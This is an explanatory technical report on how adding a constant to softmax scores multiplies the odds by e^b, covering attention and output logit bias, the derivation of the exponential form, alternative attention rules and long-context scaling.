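# Additive score boosts under softmax: why they multiply the odds, and what that means for steering language models toward chosen tokens

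## Scores, softmax and the two places where language models use it

Softmax is a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1868 to calculate how likely a physical system is to be in each of its possible states. John Bridle named it softmax in 1989, when he wanted to treat the outputs of a neural network as probabilities. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use softmax in two places. In their attention layers, it determines how much the model draws from each piece of the text so far. At the last step, it determines how likely each possible next piece is.

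Anyone with access to the scores that enter softmax can steer a language model by adding a constant b to some of them. This multiplies the odds of the chosen items by e^b. Developers use it to push a model toward certain words or toward certain parts of a prompt. These two interventions differ in what the scores represent and in how the model uses the shares that softmax produces.

### Tokens, scores and shares

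Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other units such as punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are split more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. This complicates steering because softmax gives probabilities to tokens, so someone who wants a certain word to appear more often may have to handle several fragments of it.

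A score is any raw number that goes into softmax. It may be negative and it has no upper limit. Papers usually call it a logit, at the output and also, as in *Machine Learning* (2025), in attention. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all:

share of item i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

If four items, A to D, have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of those scores add up to 11.475. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the item's share.

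| Item | Score | e^score | Share | Odds against the rest | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 64.4% | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 23.7% | 0.310 | −1.17 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 8.7% | 0.095 | −2.35 |
| D | −1 | 0.368 | 3.2% | 0.033 | −3.41 |

The shares depend only on the gaps between scores, so one score alone doesn't determine a share. A's score is 1 above B's, so A's share is e times B's. A's score is 3 above D's, so its share is e³, or about 20, times D's. If all four scores rose by 10, every exponential would grow by the same factor, and that factor would cancel in the division, leaving the shares unchanged.

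The last two columns show odds and log-odds. For a share p, the odds are p/(1−p). A has 64.4% against 35.6% for everything else, so its odds are 1.81 to 1. The odds of one item against another are the ratio of their shares. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power of e that gives that number, and it is useful here because it turns multiplication into addition: ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. Log-odds are zero at a share of 50%, positive above it and negative below. They have no upper or lower limit, whereas a share must stay between 0 and 1.

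Statisticians use "logit" to mean log-odds, but a model's logits are not log-odds in general. For example, A's score is 2, but its log-odds are 0.59. The gap between two items' scores equals the log-odds of the higher-scoring one only when there are no other items.

The KL divergence, named for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, measures how far a change has moved the whole set of shares. It is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all items, where p is an item's original share and q is its changed share. It is zero when nothing has moved and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Forcing the whole share onto A gives a divergence of ln(1/0.644), or 0.44 nats, which is small because A already had most of the share. Forcing everything onto D gives 3.44 nats. Swapping p and q generally gives a different number, so this report always puts the changed distribution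 first.

### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text so far and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the procedure for a single head and a single current token in five lines of pseudocode.

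The head first multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It also multiplies each context token's vector by two other learned matrices, one to get the token's key and the other to get its value. In teaching slides from Vassar College (2025), the query represents the current element in a comparison, the key represents a preceding element compared with it, and the value represents the content that goes into a weighted sum.

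Next the head compares the query with each key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The course chapter *Attention Variants* works through an example with the query (1, −0.5, 0.3, 0.8) and the key (0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 1.0). Their dot product is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.12 + 0.8 = 1.18. The head then divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Here d is 4, so the score is 0.59.

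Attention scores are divided by √d because dot products tend to grow with the vectors' number of entries, d. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d. *Attention Variants* reports a standard deviation of 7.87 for 10,000 random pairs with d = 64, against a predicted 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which makes training difficult, and they divided by √d to prevent this. After the division, scores for random vectors differ from one another by something like 1 or 2, so steering by adding 1 or 2 to a score is already a substantial intervention. In a trained head, the gaps need not stay in that range, and some will be much wider.

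A model that writes from left to right must not look at later tokens during training, since those contain the answer. Transformers prevent this with a mask, which *Beyond Language* (2024) describes as a matrix of zeros and negative infinities that the model adds to the scaled scores before softmax. Adding zero leaves a score unchanged, while adding negative infinity makes its exponential zero, so that token gets no share of the attention. Ordinary transformers therefore already make an additive change to attention scores, in its most extreme form.

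Softmax then turns the remaining scores into shares over the context tokens. The head multiplies each value vector by its token's share and adds the results. It passes on this weighted average, called the read-out. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, describe the last stage in terms of messages. A further matrix converts each value vector into a message, and the head adds the share-weighted average of the messages to the current token's vector. The same paper leaves out the constant terms that some models add to queries and keys, partly because softmax nullifies their effect. For example, a constant in the keys adds the same amount to every context token's score for a given query. That amount cancels, just as the 10 did above, so an addition to the scores changes the shares only if it differs between tokens.

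Many heads do this at once, each with its own matrices and so its own scores and shares. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer and stacked the layers six deep. Each head produces a separate share for a token from every token that attends to it, so no single figure measures how much attention the model gives that token.

### The output layer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the most recent token's vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces tens of thousands of scores, one per token, and softmax turns them into shares over the whole vocabulary.

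Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give shares of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest share, here "all". Jurafsky and Martin write that in practice this gives generic and often repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random with each token's share as its chance. The system appends the drawn token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

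Plain sampling has its own weakness. Each odd, unlikely token has a tiny share, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. The usual remedy is temperature, a number T by which the system divides every score before softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the gaps between scores widen and the top tokens gain, and above 1 the gaps narrow. In the toy example "all" rises from 44% to 59% at T = 0.5 and to 95% at T = 0.1, while at T = 10 the four words lie between 23% and 27%. The items A to D behave the same way:

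| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 45.5% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |

Phuong and Hutter define temperature by raising each share to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the shares sum to one. This gives the same result as dividing each score by T before applying softmax, because (e^s)^(1/T) = e^(s/T).

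### Blending and drawing

The arithmetic is the same in both places, but the shares are used differently. Suppose that A to D are context tokens and that one entry of their value vectors is 10, 20, 30 and 40, respectively. The read-out in that entry is 0.644 × 10 + 0.237 × 20 + 0.087 × 30 + 0.032 × 40, which is about 15.1. This is a weighted average of all four values, so D contributes with a weight of 3.2% every time the head runs.

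Now suppose that A to D are vocabulary tokens at the output. The model writes one whole token at each step, so A's 64% is its chance of being chosen. D's 3.2% share has no effect on most draws, but when D is drawn, it stays in the text and becomes part of the input to every later step. If the same four shares recurred at 100 steps in a row, the chance that D appeared at least once would be about 96%.

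An attention share also affects the finished text much less directly than an output share, which is the chance that the model writes the token. Changing an attention share alters a read-out, which alters a vector that passes through the remaining layers before it affects the output scores.

### Two kinds of boost

A boost is a constant b added to the scores of chosen tokens before softmax, and a negative boost suppresses those tokens. "Biasing a model toward chosen tokens" can mean two things, depending on which softmax receives the boost.

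An attention boost raises the shares of chosen context tokens in one or more heads, which changes the information the model takes from the context. If a long prompt includes the instruction "answer in French", for example, a developer might boost the tokens of that instruction so that their values make up more of each read-out. An output boost raises the probabilities of chosen vocabulary tokens, which changes what the model writes. Boosting "Bonjour" would make the model more likely to write it, whether or not anyone had asked for French. Several companies offer output boosts to programmers under the name logit bias.

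The two boosts also differ in what a person can choose to favour. An attention boost applies to positions, so it can favour only the third "not" in a prompt, but it cannot favour a word that the prompt does not contain. An output boost can favour any token in the vocabulary, whether or not it appears in the prompt, but it cannot distinguish one meaning of a token from another.

Suppression at the output can also effectively rule out a token, much like the mask in attention. The decoding loop in *Attention Variants* sets the score of the end-of-text token to minus one billion, which makes its probability effectively zero and keeps the model writing until it reaches the required length.

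The effect of a boost depends on where in the calculation it is added. A boost of 2 added to a raw dot product, before the division by √64, raises the softmax input by 0.25. A boost of 2 added to an output score, before division by a temperature of 0.5, raises the softmax input by 4, which is 16 times as much.

Anyone setting b needs to know how much a boost of a given size changes the tokens' shares, and how large it must be to override a preference the model has learned. They also need to know how far the boost shifts the distribution, measured by KL divergence, and how much it lowers the quality of the text. For attention, they need to know whether giving an instruction a larger share makes the model follow it. Because shares always add up to one, anything the chosen tokens gain comes from the other tokens, which nobody meant to change.

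## Why adding to a score multiplies the odds

Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides by the sum of the results. Exponentials turn addition into multiplication: e^(s+b) = e^b × e^s. Adding a boost of b to an item's score therefore multiplies its exponential by e^b. The sum in the denominator also grows, so the item's share rises by a smaller factor. But all the items have the same denominator, so it cancels in the ratio of any two shares.

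### The derivation

Let X be the sum of e^s over the boosted items and Y the sum over all the others. Before the boost the denominator is X + Y. Adding b to each boosted score multiplies every term in X by e^b and leaves Y alone, so the new shares are:

share of a boosted item i = e^b · e^(s_i) / (e^b·X + Y)

share of an unboosted item j = e^(s_j) / (e^b·X + Y)

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives their ratio:

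share of i / share of j = e^b · e^(s_i − s_j)

Before the boost, this ratio was e^(s_i − s_j). The boost multiplies it by exactly e^b, regardless of the two scores or the number of other items.

Two boosted items both have e^b in the numerator, so it cancels and their ratio doesn't change. The ratio between two unboosted items doesn't change either. The boost only moves probability from the unboosted group to the boosted group, and it multiplies the boosted group's combined odds against the rest by e^b, from X/Y to e^b·X/Y.

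The earlier items A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. C and D together have 11.9% of the probability, or odds of 0.135. Adding 2 to both scores multiplies those odds by e², or 7.39, which brings them to exactly 1, so C and D together have half the probability. C rises from 8.7% to 36.6% and D from 3.2% to 13.4%, while A falls from 64.4% to 36.6% and B from 23.7% to 13.4%. A's share is still e times B's, and C's is still e times D's.

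A boost of b multiplies an item's odds by the full e^b only against unboosted items. C's odds against everything else, including D, rose from 0.095 to 0.576, a factor of about 6, because D received the same boost. Boosting twenty synonyms at once multiplies each one's odds against everything else by less than e^b, although the odds of the twenty as a group rise by the full factor.

### Odds, log-odds and shares

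It is common to hear that a boost has an exponential effect. That is true of the odds: they grow by a factor of e^b, so doubling the boost squares the multiplier. The log-odds grow in a straight line, by b itself, since ln(e^b × odds) = b + ln(odds). This is also why boosts stack, and adding 1 and then 2 has the same effect as adding 3. The share follows neither pattern. If the boosted items start with a joint share of P, they end with

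new share = e^b·P / (e^b·P + 1 − P)

Plotted against b, this is an S-curve. It is nearly flat near 0%, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again near 100%, which it never reaches. C and D start at 11.9%. A boost of 2 takes them to 50%, another 2 to 88.1%, and another 2 to 98.2%. Each step multiplies the odds by 7.39 and adds 2 to the log-odds, but the gains in share are 38, 38 and 10 points.

People probably still say loosely that a boost raises a token's probability exponentially because most tokens have tiny probabilities, and for those it is nearly true. A boost of 1 takes a token from 0.1% to 0.27%, almost exactly a factor of e. Once a token's probability is close to 100%, each additional boost of 1 instead divides the combined probability of all other tokens by nearly e.

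### Adding the same amount to every score

If the boost covers every item, Y is zero and e^b cancels out of every share, a property called shift invariance. Boosting some tokens by b therefore has the same effect as suppressing all the others by b, because the two sets of scores differ by b for every token.

The key bias, a constant vector that many transformers add to every key, should have no effect for the same reason. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* on four trained models, the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BART. They replaced the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, then fed in 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning. No entry in the final vectors changed by more than about 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding error. Replacing the query or value biases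 in the same way changed some entries by as much as 100.

On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large's accuracy was 90.6% with either its own key biases or random ones, but fell to 41.0% with random query biases. Namazifar and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch without a key bias, and its average test loss was 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 with one.

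The key bias cancels only if it adds the same amount to every token's score, as it does when the scores are plain dot products. Many newer models record position by rotating each key by an angle that depends on its token's position. If the model adds the bias before the rotation, the bias points in a different direction at each position, so it adds a different amount to each token's score and no longer cancels.

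### Why the function has to be exponential

Softmax could have used some other function f, making each share proportional to f(score). The simplest candidate is the score itself, but it fails if scores can be negative. The shares have a common denominator, which would have to be positive to give a positive score a positive share, and negative to give a negative score a positive share. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (Riday, Shajalal and Stevens, 2026) proves this for a problem unrelated to language, that of dividing a member's standing between several groups, such as a legislator's between two committees, when the member helps one group and duplicates work in another.

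So f has to be positive, but plenty of functions are. Suppose we also want a boost to have a predictable effect, so that adding b to an item's score changes its ratio against any unboosted item by a factor that depends on b and not on the starting score. For a continuous, positive f, that leaves only exponentials:

1. Raising a score from x to x + b changes the ratio by f(x+b)/f(x). Call the required factor g(b). Then f(x+b) = g(b)·f(x) for every x and b.
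2. Setting x = 0 gives g(b) = f(b)/f(0).
3. Write h(x) for f(x)/f(0). Dividing the equation in step 1 by f(0) turns it into h(x+b) = h(x)·h(b).
4. Take logarithms and write L for ln h. Now L(x+b) = L(x) + L(b), which mathematicians know as Cauchy's equation.
5. It follows that L(2) = 2·L(1), that L(½) is half of L(1), and in general that L(r) = r·L(1) for every fraction r. Since L is continuous, the same holds for all the numbers between the fractions. With β for L(1), this gives f(x) = f(0)·e^(βx).

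The constant f(0) cancels when we divide by the sum, leaving softmax with one free number, β, which is 1 divided by the temperature. β must be positive for higher scores to get higher shares, but the argument doesn't determine its size. Using another base only rescales β, since 2^x is e^(0.693x).

For comparison, the function f(x) = 2 + arctan(x) is also positive, smooth and increasing, and it gives valid shares. But raising a score from 0 to 1 increases f by 39%, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases f by only 2%. The effect of a boost of 1 therefore depends on the token's starting score.

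In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives Cauchy's equation without assuming that shares are proportional to anything. He starts from a premise that looks weaker, that the ratio of two options' shares depends only on the gap between their scores. With three options, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, while the corresponding gaps add. The function that turns gaps into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and requiring better options to get higher shares rules out the pathological solutions.

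The proof fails with only two options because there is no such chain. One counterexample is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which McFadden (1976) describes in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. In this model, the chance of picking one of two options is the area under a normal curve up to the gap between their scores. The chance depends only on the gap, but if the curve's standard deviation is 1, widening the gap from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 5.3, and widening it from 1 to 2 multiplies them by 8.1.

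### Luce's axiom and the two buses

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the softmax formula from an axiom about choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) states the axiom in terms of a large set of options and a smaller set within it. The probability of choosing an option in the smaller set equals the probability that the choice falls in that set, times the probability of choosing the option when only that set is on offer. Softmax probabilities satisfy this axiom. For example, A's 64.4% is the 88.1% that A and B have together, times the 73.1% that A would have if A and B were the only items.

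Luce's choice axiom is equivalent to what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Luce proved that if every option always has a nonzero probability, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a number so that the softmax of the available options' numbers gives their probabilities.

Luce's theorem is a weaker result than the proof that the function must be exponential. It provides a positive weight for each option, and any positive weight w can be written as e^(ln w), but it does not determine how those weights depend on a measured or computed score. McFadden shows this with shares proportional to any positive, increasing function of a score. All such rules satisfy independence, as does the arctan rule, and softmax is the case where the function is exponential. Luce's axiom therefore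 explains why, under the boost rule, two unboosted items keep their ratio. Having the same multiplier at every starting score is an additional requirement that requires the exponential.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom that later became known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. In the version in *Debreu’s choice model*, people choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a nearly identical red bus arrives. The car should keep its probability, and the two buses should split what the blue bus had. If the original split was even, the car should get 50% and each bus 25%. Softmax with three equal scores gives each option a third, so the car's probability drops from 50% to about 33%.

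EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models* show that two buses with equal scores act like a single bus whose score is higher by ln 2, so adding a duplicate is equivalent to a boost of about 0.69. The nested logit model, a standard fix, groups the buses and multiplies this ln 2 by a factor between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from data. With no shrinkage, the buses together get two thirds of the travellers, and as the factor approaches zero, their share falls towards half.

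Replacing the exponential with another function would not help. McFadden gives a similar example, with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour, and concludes that no rule based only on each option's average score can get such cases right. The rule must also account for which options resemble each other.

Debreu's objection has little force against an unmodified language model. He was criticising softmax as a description of people whose preferences stay fixed while the available options change. A language model's vocabulary stays the same from one step to the next, and training has fitted the scores to that vocabulary. If "gray" and "grey" are both tokens, they don't get a double share of the probability, because a well-trained model scores each according to how often it appears in such a context.

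The objection does apply to a boost. Raising the score of "gray" lowers the probabilities of "grey" and every unrelated token by the same proportion, whereas if a writer switched to American spelling, the added probability would all come from "grey". The objection also applies when the set of options changes. Pitis imagines a model choosing among 11 complete answers with equal scores, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a total of 91% and the one different answer 9%. Repeating an instruction in a prompt should have a similar effect in attention. If a head gives both copies the same score, their combined odds are double those of a single copy, though in practice the copies are at different positions, so their scores will differ somewhat.

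### Rules that change the multiplier

A fixed multiplier is convenient for steering, but language models can do without it. In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026) split softmax into exponentiating and dividing by the sum, and find that the division is what matters for performance. They replaced the exponential with softplus, ln(1 + e^x), and rescaled the scores in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The modified model did slightly better than one with ordinary attention at its training length and held up better on longer texts.

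The effect of a boost under such a rule follows from arithmetic. The table compares five rules on items A to D when only D gets a boost of 2.

| Rule | Growth of D's weight relative to A's | Effect of adding 10 to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | × 7.39 | None |
| Softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator | × 7.39 | The total weight moves closer to 1 |
| Softplus, then division by the sum | × 4.19 | The shares move closer together |
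| Sigmoid, with no correction for length | × 2.72 | Every weight moves close to 1 |
| Sparsemax | D stays at zero | None |

Softplus is close to e^x for very negative scores and close to x for large positive ones, so the same boost multiplies a token's weight by less when its score is already high. Before the division, a boost of 1 multiplies the weight of a token with a score of −4 by 2.68, and that of a token with a score of 4 by 1.25.

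Sigmoid attention omits softmax's division by the total. Each token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), whatever the other tokens' scores are. A boost of b multiplies the odds of that token's weight by exactly e^b and leaves the other weights unchanged, but the ratio of its weight to another token's grows by a factor of less than e^b. In practice, that factor may be close to e^b. Gao and colleagues describe the original design as subtracting the logarithm of the text's length from every score, which puts the scores in a region where the sigmoid curve is nearly exponential. They also found that the design's loss rose sharply on texts of about 8,000 tokens after training on 1,024.

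Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from every score and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to one. On A to D, it gives A all the weight. D gets nothing until its boost exceeds 2, then reaches 50% at a boost of 3 and 100% at 4. No multiplier can describe this change, because D's share starts at zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Sparsemax also breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis fixed two options' scores at 1 and 0, drew the other scores at random 500 times and measured how much the ratio of the two options' shares varied. Within a family of rules that includes both softmax and sparsemax, only softmax kept the ratio constant.

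Some production models make a gentler change by adding an extra term to the denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One adds 1 to the sum, which Miller proposed in 2023 as off-by-one attention. The other adds e^s, with s learned for each head, as in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. In both, the extra term acts like one more item that contributes nothing to the read-out, so adding b to a token's score still multiplies its odds against an unboosted token by e^b.

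Softmax is no longer shift-invariant with an extra 1 in the denominator. The items A to D then leave 8.0% of the weight unused, and adding 2 to all four scores cuts that to 1.2%. Boosting every token in the context equally has no effect under ordinary softmax, but here it would increase the head's total attention weight. A key bias would stop being redundant for the same reason.

Multiplying the chosen tokens' shares by m after softmax, then rescaling all the shares to add up to one, is exactly equivalent to adding ln m to the chosen tokens' scores before softmax. A method that doubles certain attention weights and renormalises is therefore the same as a boost of about 0.69. Without the rescaling, the ratios of the chosen tokens' shares to the others still change by a factor of m, but the other tokens keep their original shares and the read-out is no longer an average.

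Other reweightings do change the rule. Bae and colleagues multiply all of a head's shares by a number computed from the input, then add a small equal amount to each, which weakens the effect of any boost applied before softmax. If the head scales the shares of A to D by 0.8 and adds 0.05 to each, a boost of 2 on D raises its weight relative to A's by a factor of 3.2 instead of 7.4. Gao and colleagues add a sharpening stage that sets every below-average share to zero, raises the remaining shares to a power and rescales them. If this stage were applied to the softmax shares of A to D, D would end up with zero even after a boost of 2, because its share would be 19.7% and the average is 25%.

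### Additive terms in trained models

Some models have built-in boosts, either learned in training or fixed beforehand. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", represents distance by subtracting from each attention score an amount proportional to how far back the token lies. Each head has its own rate, which is set before training and stays fixed while the rest of the model learns. Because the subtraction grows by the same amount with each step back, the token's weight shrinks by the same percentage each time. In a head with a rate of ½ per token, each step multiplies the weight by 0.61, and ten steps leave the token with 0.7% of the weight it would have had. At a rate of 1/256, ten steps reduce the weight by about 4%.

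Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, train vision transformers to learn a separate boost for every token. These models cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Each head multiplies a token's vector by a learned vector to get a single number b, and adds b to that token's score for every query. The paper describes the effect as a gate of e^b on the token's weight, which is the boost rule with b set by training. The learned boosts correlated with each token's average score across queries, at about 0.5 in early layers and 0.98 in the last ones.

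Because the model can compute b before anything else in the head, Herr and colleagues use it to decide which tokens the head can skip. Skipping a token is the same as giving it a boost of minus infinity. In one mid-sized model, they kept 90% of the tokens in the first layer, falling steadily to 10% in the last. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from 79.8% to 78.6%, and the time per image fell from 92 to 63 milliseconds. They needed to train the model with skipping, as accuracy was 76.9% when they added it only after training.

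Models with a query bias already have a term of this kind. Adding a constant vector to the query adds that vector's dot product with each key to the key's score. The added amount differs between context tokens, so it doesn't cancel in the softmax, and it doesn't depend on the current token. It is therefore a learned boost for each context token, as in Herr and colleagues' design. This probably explains much of the damage when Namazifar and colleagues put random numbers into RoBERTa's query biases, which in effect gave every context token an arbitrary boost.

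A person can also add a term to the scores after training. Xia (2026) does this in *MORE* with FLUX, an image generator that tends to lose one subject when a user asks for two. FLUX's attention covers the words of the prompt and the patches of the picture together. Xia adds 2 to the scores between each region of the picture and the words for the subject that belongs there, and subtracts 1 between the regions of different subjects. Both amounts shrink towards zero as the image takes shape. At the start they multiply the odds by 7.4 and 0.37, so a region can still draw on the other subject's words. Fewer images contained both subjects when masks of minus infinity replaced these boosts. The complete method, which includes several other changes, kept both subjects in 94% of images from a pool of ten subjects, compared with 23% without the boosts and the other changes at generation time. Boosting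 only the subjects' words, without specifying regions, recovered about half of that gain.

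## How much a boost of a given size changes

Xia's boost of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 wherever it applies, but its effect on a token's share depends on how large that share was before. If a token, or a group of tokens with the same boost, starts with a share of p, its new share is

p′ = e^b·p / (1 + (e^b − 1)·p)

This is the earlier formula for a group's share, with the denominator written as the old total, 1, plus the amount the multiplication added.

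| Boost | Multiplier | From one in a million (0.0001%) | From 1% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.0002% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.00027% | 2.7% | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.00074% | 6.9% | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.0020% | 16.9% | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% | 60.0% | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 99.6% | 99.995% | 99.9995% |

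A boost of 2 raises a 50% chance to 88%, but a 1% chance to only 6.9%. With a boost of 5, the 1% token becomes more likely than all other tokens combined, while a one-in-a-million token comes up about once in 6,700 draws. A boost of 10 makes the 1% token almost certain but raises the one-in-a-million token to only 2.2%.

Multiplying the share itself by e^b is a good approximation as long as the result is well below 1. This is true for nearly the whole one-in-a-million column, but not for the 1% token at a boost of 5, where the shortcut would give 148%.

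A boost of size b adds the most percentage points when it moves a token's log-odds from −b/2 to +b/2, across the middle of the S-curve. There, a boost of 2 raises the token's probability from 26.9% to 73.1%, and a boost of 5 raises it from 7.6% to 92.4%.

The formula applies to a token's share in the softmax at a single step, and it can give the wrong result when applied to a share averaged over many steps. Suppose one token has a 1% share at every step, while another has 50% at one step in fifty and one in a million at all the others. Both average 1%. A boost of 5 raises the first token's average to 60% but the second's only to about 2%, because the second token's share is either already high or far too low for a boost of 5 to matter.

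### The boost needed to reach a target share

Often the question runs the other way: someone has a share in mind and wants to know what boost will produce it. A boost adds b to the log-odds, so moving a share from s to u takes

b = log-odds(u) − log-odds(s) = ln(u/(1−u)) − ln(s/(1−s))

The log-odds of 1% are −4.6 and those of 50% are 0, so going from 1% to 50% takes a boost of 4.6. Going from 1% to 99% takes 9.2, because the log-odds of 99% are 4.6. A one-in-a-million token has log-odds of −13.8 and needs a boost of 13.8 to reach 50%. When a token's probability is small, multiplying it by ten takes a boost of about 2.3, which is ln 10. Going from 99% to 99.9% also takes about 2.3, because it divides the remaining probability by ten.

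*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this inverse formula for attention boosts, and *Watermarkability* (Deng, Seif and Xie, 2026) uses it for output boosts. Both recompute b as the starting share changes. The formula has no finite answer if the starting share is exactly 0 or 1, so *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* leaves those cases unchanged. *Watermarkability* sets the boost to zero whenever the chosen tokens already have the target share.

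Recomputing the boost matters because its effect depends heavily on the token's starting share. A developer who expects a token to start at 1% and wants it at 50% would choose a boost of 4.6. That boost would raise the token to only 9% if it started at 0.1%, but to 92% if it started at 10%. Starting shares vary this much between steps at the output and between heads in attention.

### Longer contexts need larger boosts

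In attention, a token can start with a low share because the context is long. If a head gives all n tokens the same score, each has a share of 1/n. The odds of any one token are then 1 to n−1, so it needs a boost of ln(n−1) to get half the attention.

| Tokens in context | Starting share | Boost needed for half | Share after a boost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 4.6 | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 12.9% |
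| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.015% |

The boost needed grows slowly, by about 0.69 each time the context doubles. But a boost set on short prompts and left unchanged will do very little on long ones. The last row applies to real systems, since the open-weight model *Kimi K3* has a context window of a million tokens.

To receive half the attention, a whole instruction needs a smaller boost per token than a single token would. If all n tokens in the context otherwise have equal scores, boosting k of them by ln((n−k)/k) gives those k tokens half the attention in total. For a 20-token instruction, that boost is 3.9 in a context of 1,000 tokens and 10.8 in a context of a million.

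Trained attention heads do not score all tokens equally, and a head that has found something relevant may give it a large share even in a long text. But the same arithmetic applies without a boost. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) states that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the largest attention share approaches zero as the context grows. Researchers call this attention fading. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the reason retrieval suffers at the million-token scale.

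One remedy is to widen the gaps between scores by multiplying them all by a factor that grows with the length of the context. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies each score by s·ln n, where each head learns its own s. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the logarithm with a simple model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. A token scores 1 against itself and a lower number ρ against each of the other n−1 tokens. After multiplication by γ·ln n, its own exponential is n^γ, and the others add up to (n−1)·n^(γρ). These are nearly equal when γ(1−ρ) = 1, which makes the gap between the scaled scores ln n. As n grows, a smaller γ spreads attention almost evenly over the whole context, and a larger γ makes each token attend only to itself. A boost of ln n is also almost exactly what a single token needs to take half the attention from equal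 rivals.

Researchers disagree about whether ln n is the right factor. This factor is based on the assumption that the rivals stay equally far below the top score as their number grows. If the scores are instead independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest pulls further ahead as n increases, and Chen and colleagues find that a factor proportional to the square root of ln n is enough.

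Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace both assumptions with a count, N(t), of the tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest. The critical factor is the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all t above zero. If all the other tokens score Δ below the highest, this gives ln n/Δ, in agreement with Chen and colleagues. If many tokens score just below the highest, separating them takes a larger factor.

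Hayase and Karakida also tried different powers of ln n on Qwen-7B-Chat, using texts longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained on. The model predicted text best with powers between 2 and 2.5, while its default is 1. But when they trained a small GPT model (124 million parameters) with a separate learned factor for each length, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted those factors best. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a different rule, n^(2/(d−1)), where d is the embedding dimension. With d = 128, that factor would rise by only 11% between a thousand tokens and a million, while ln n doubles.

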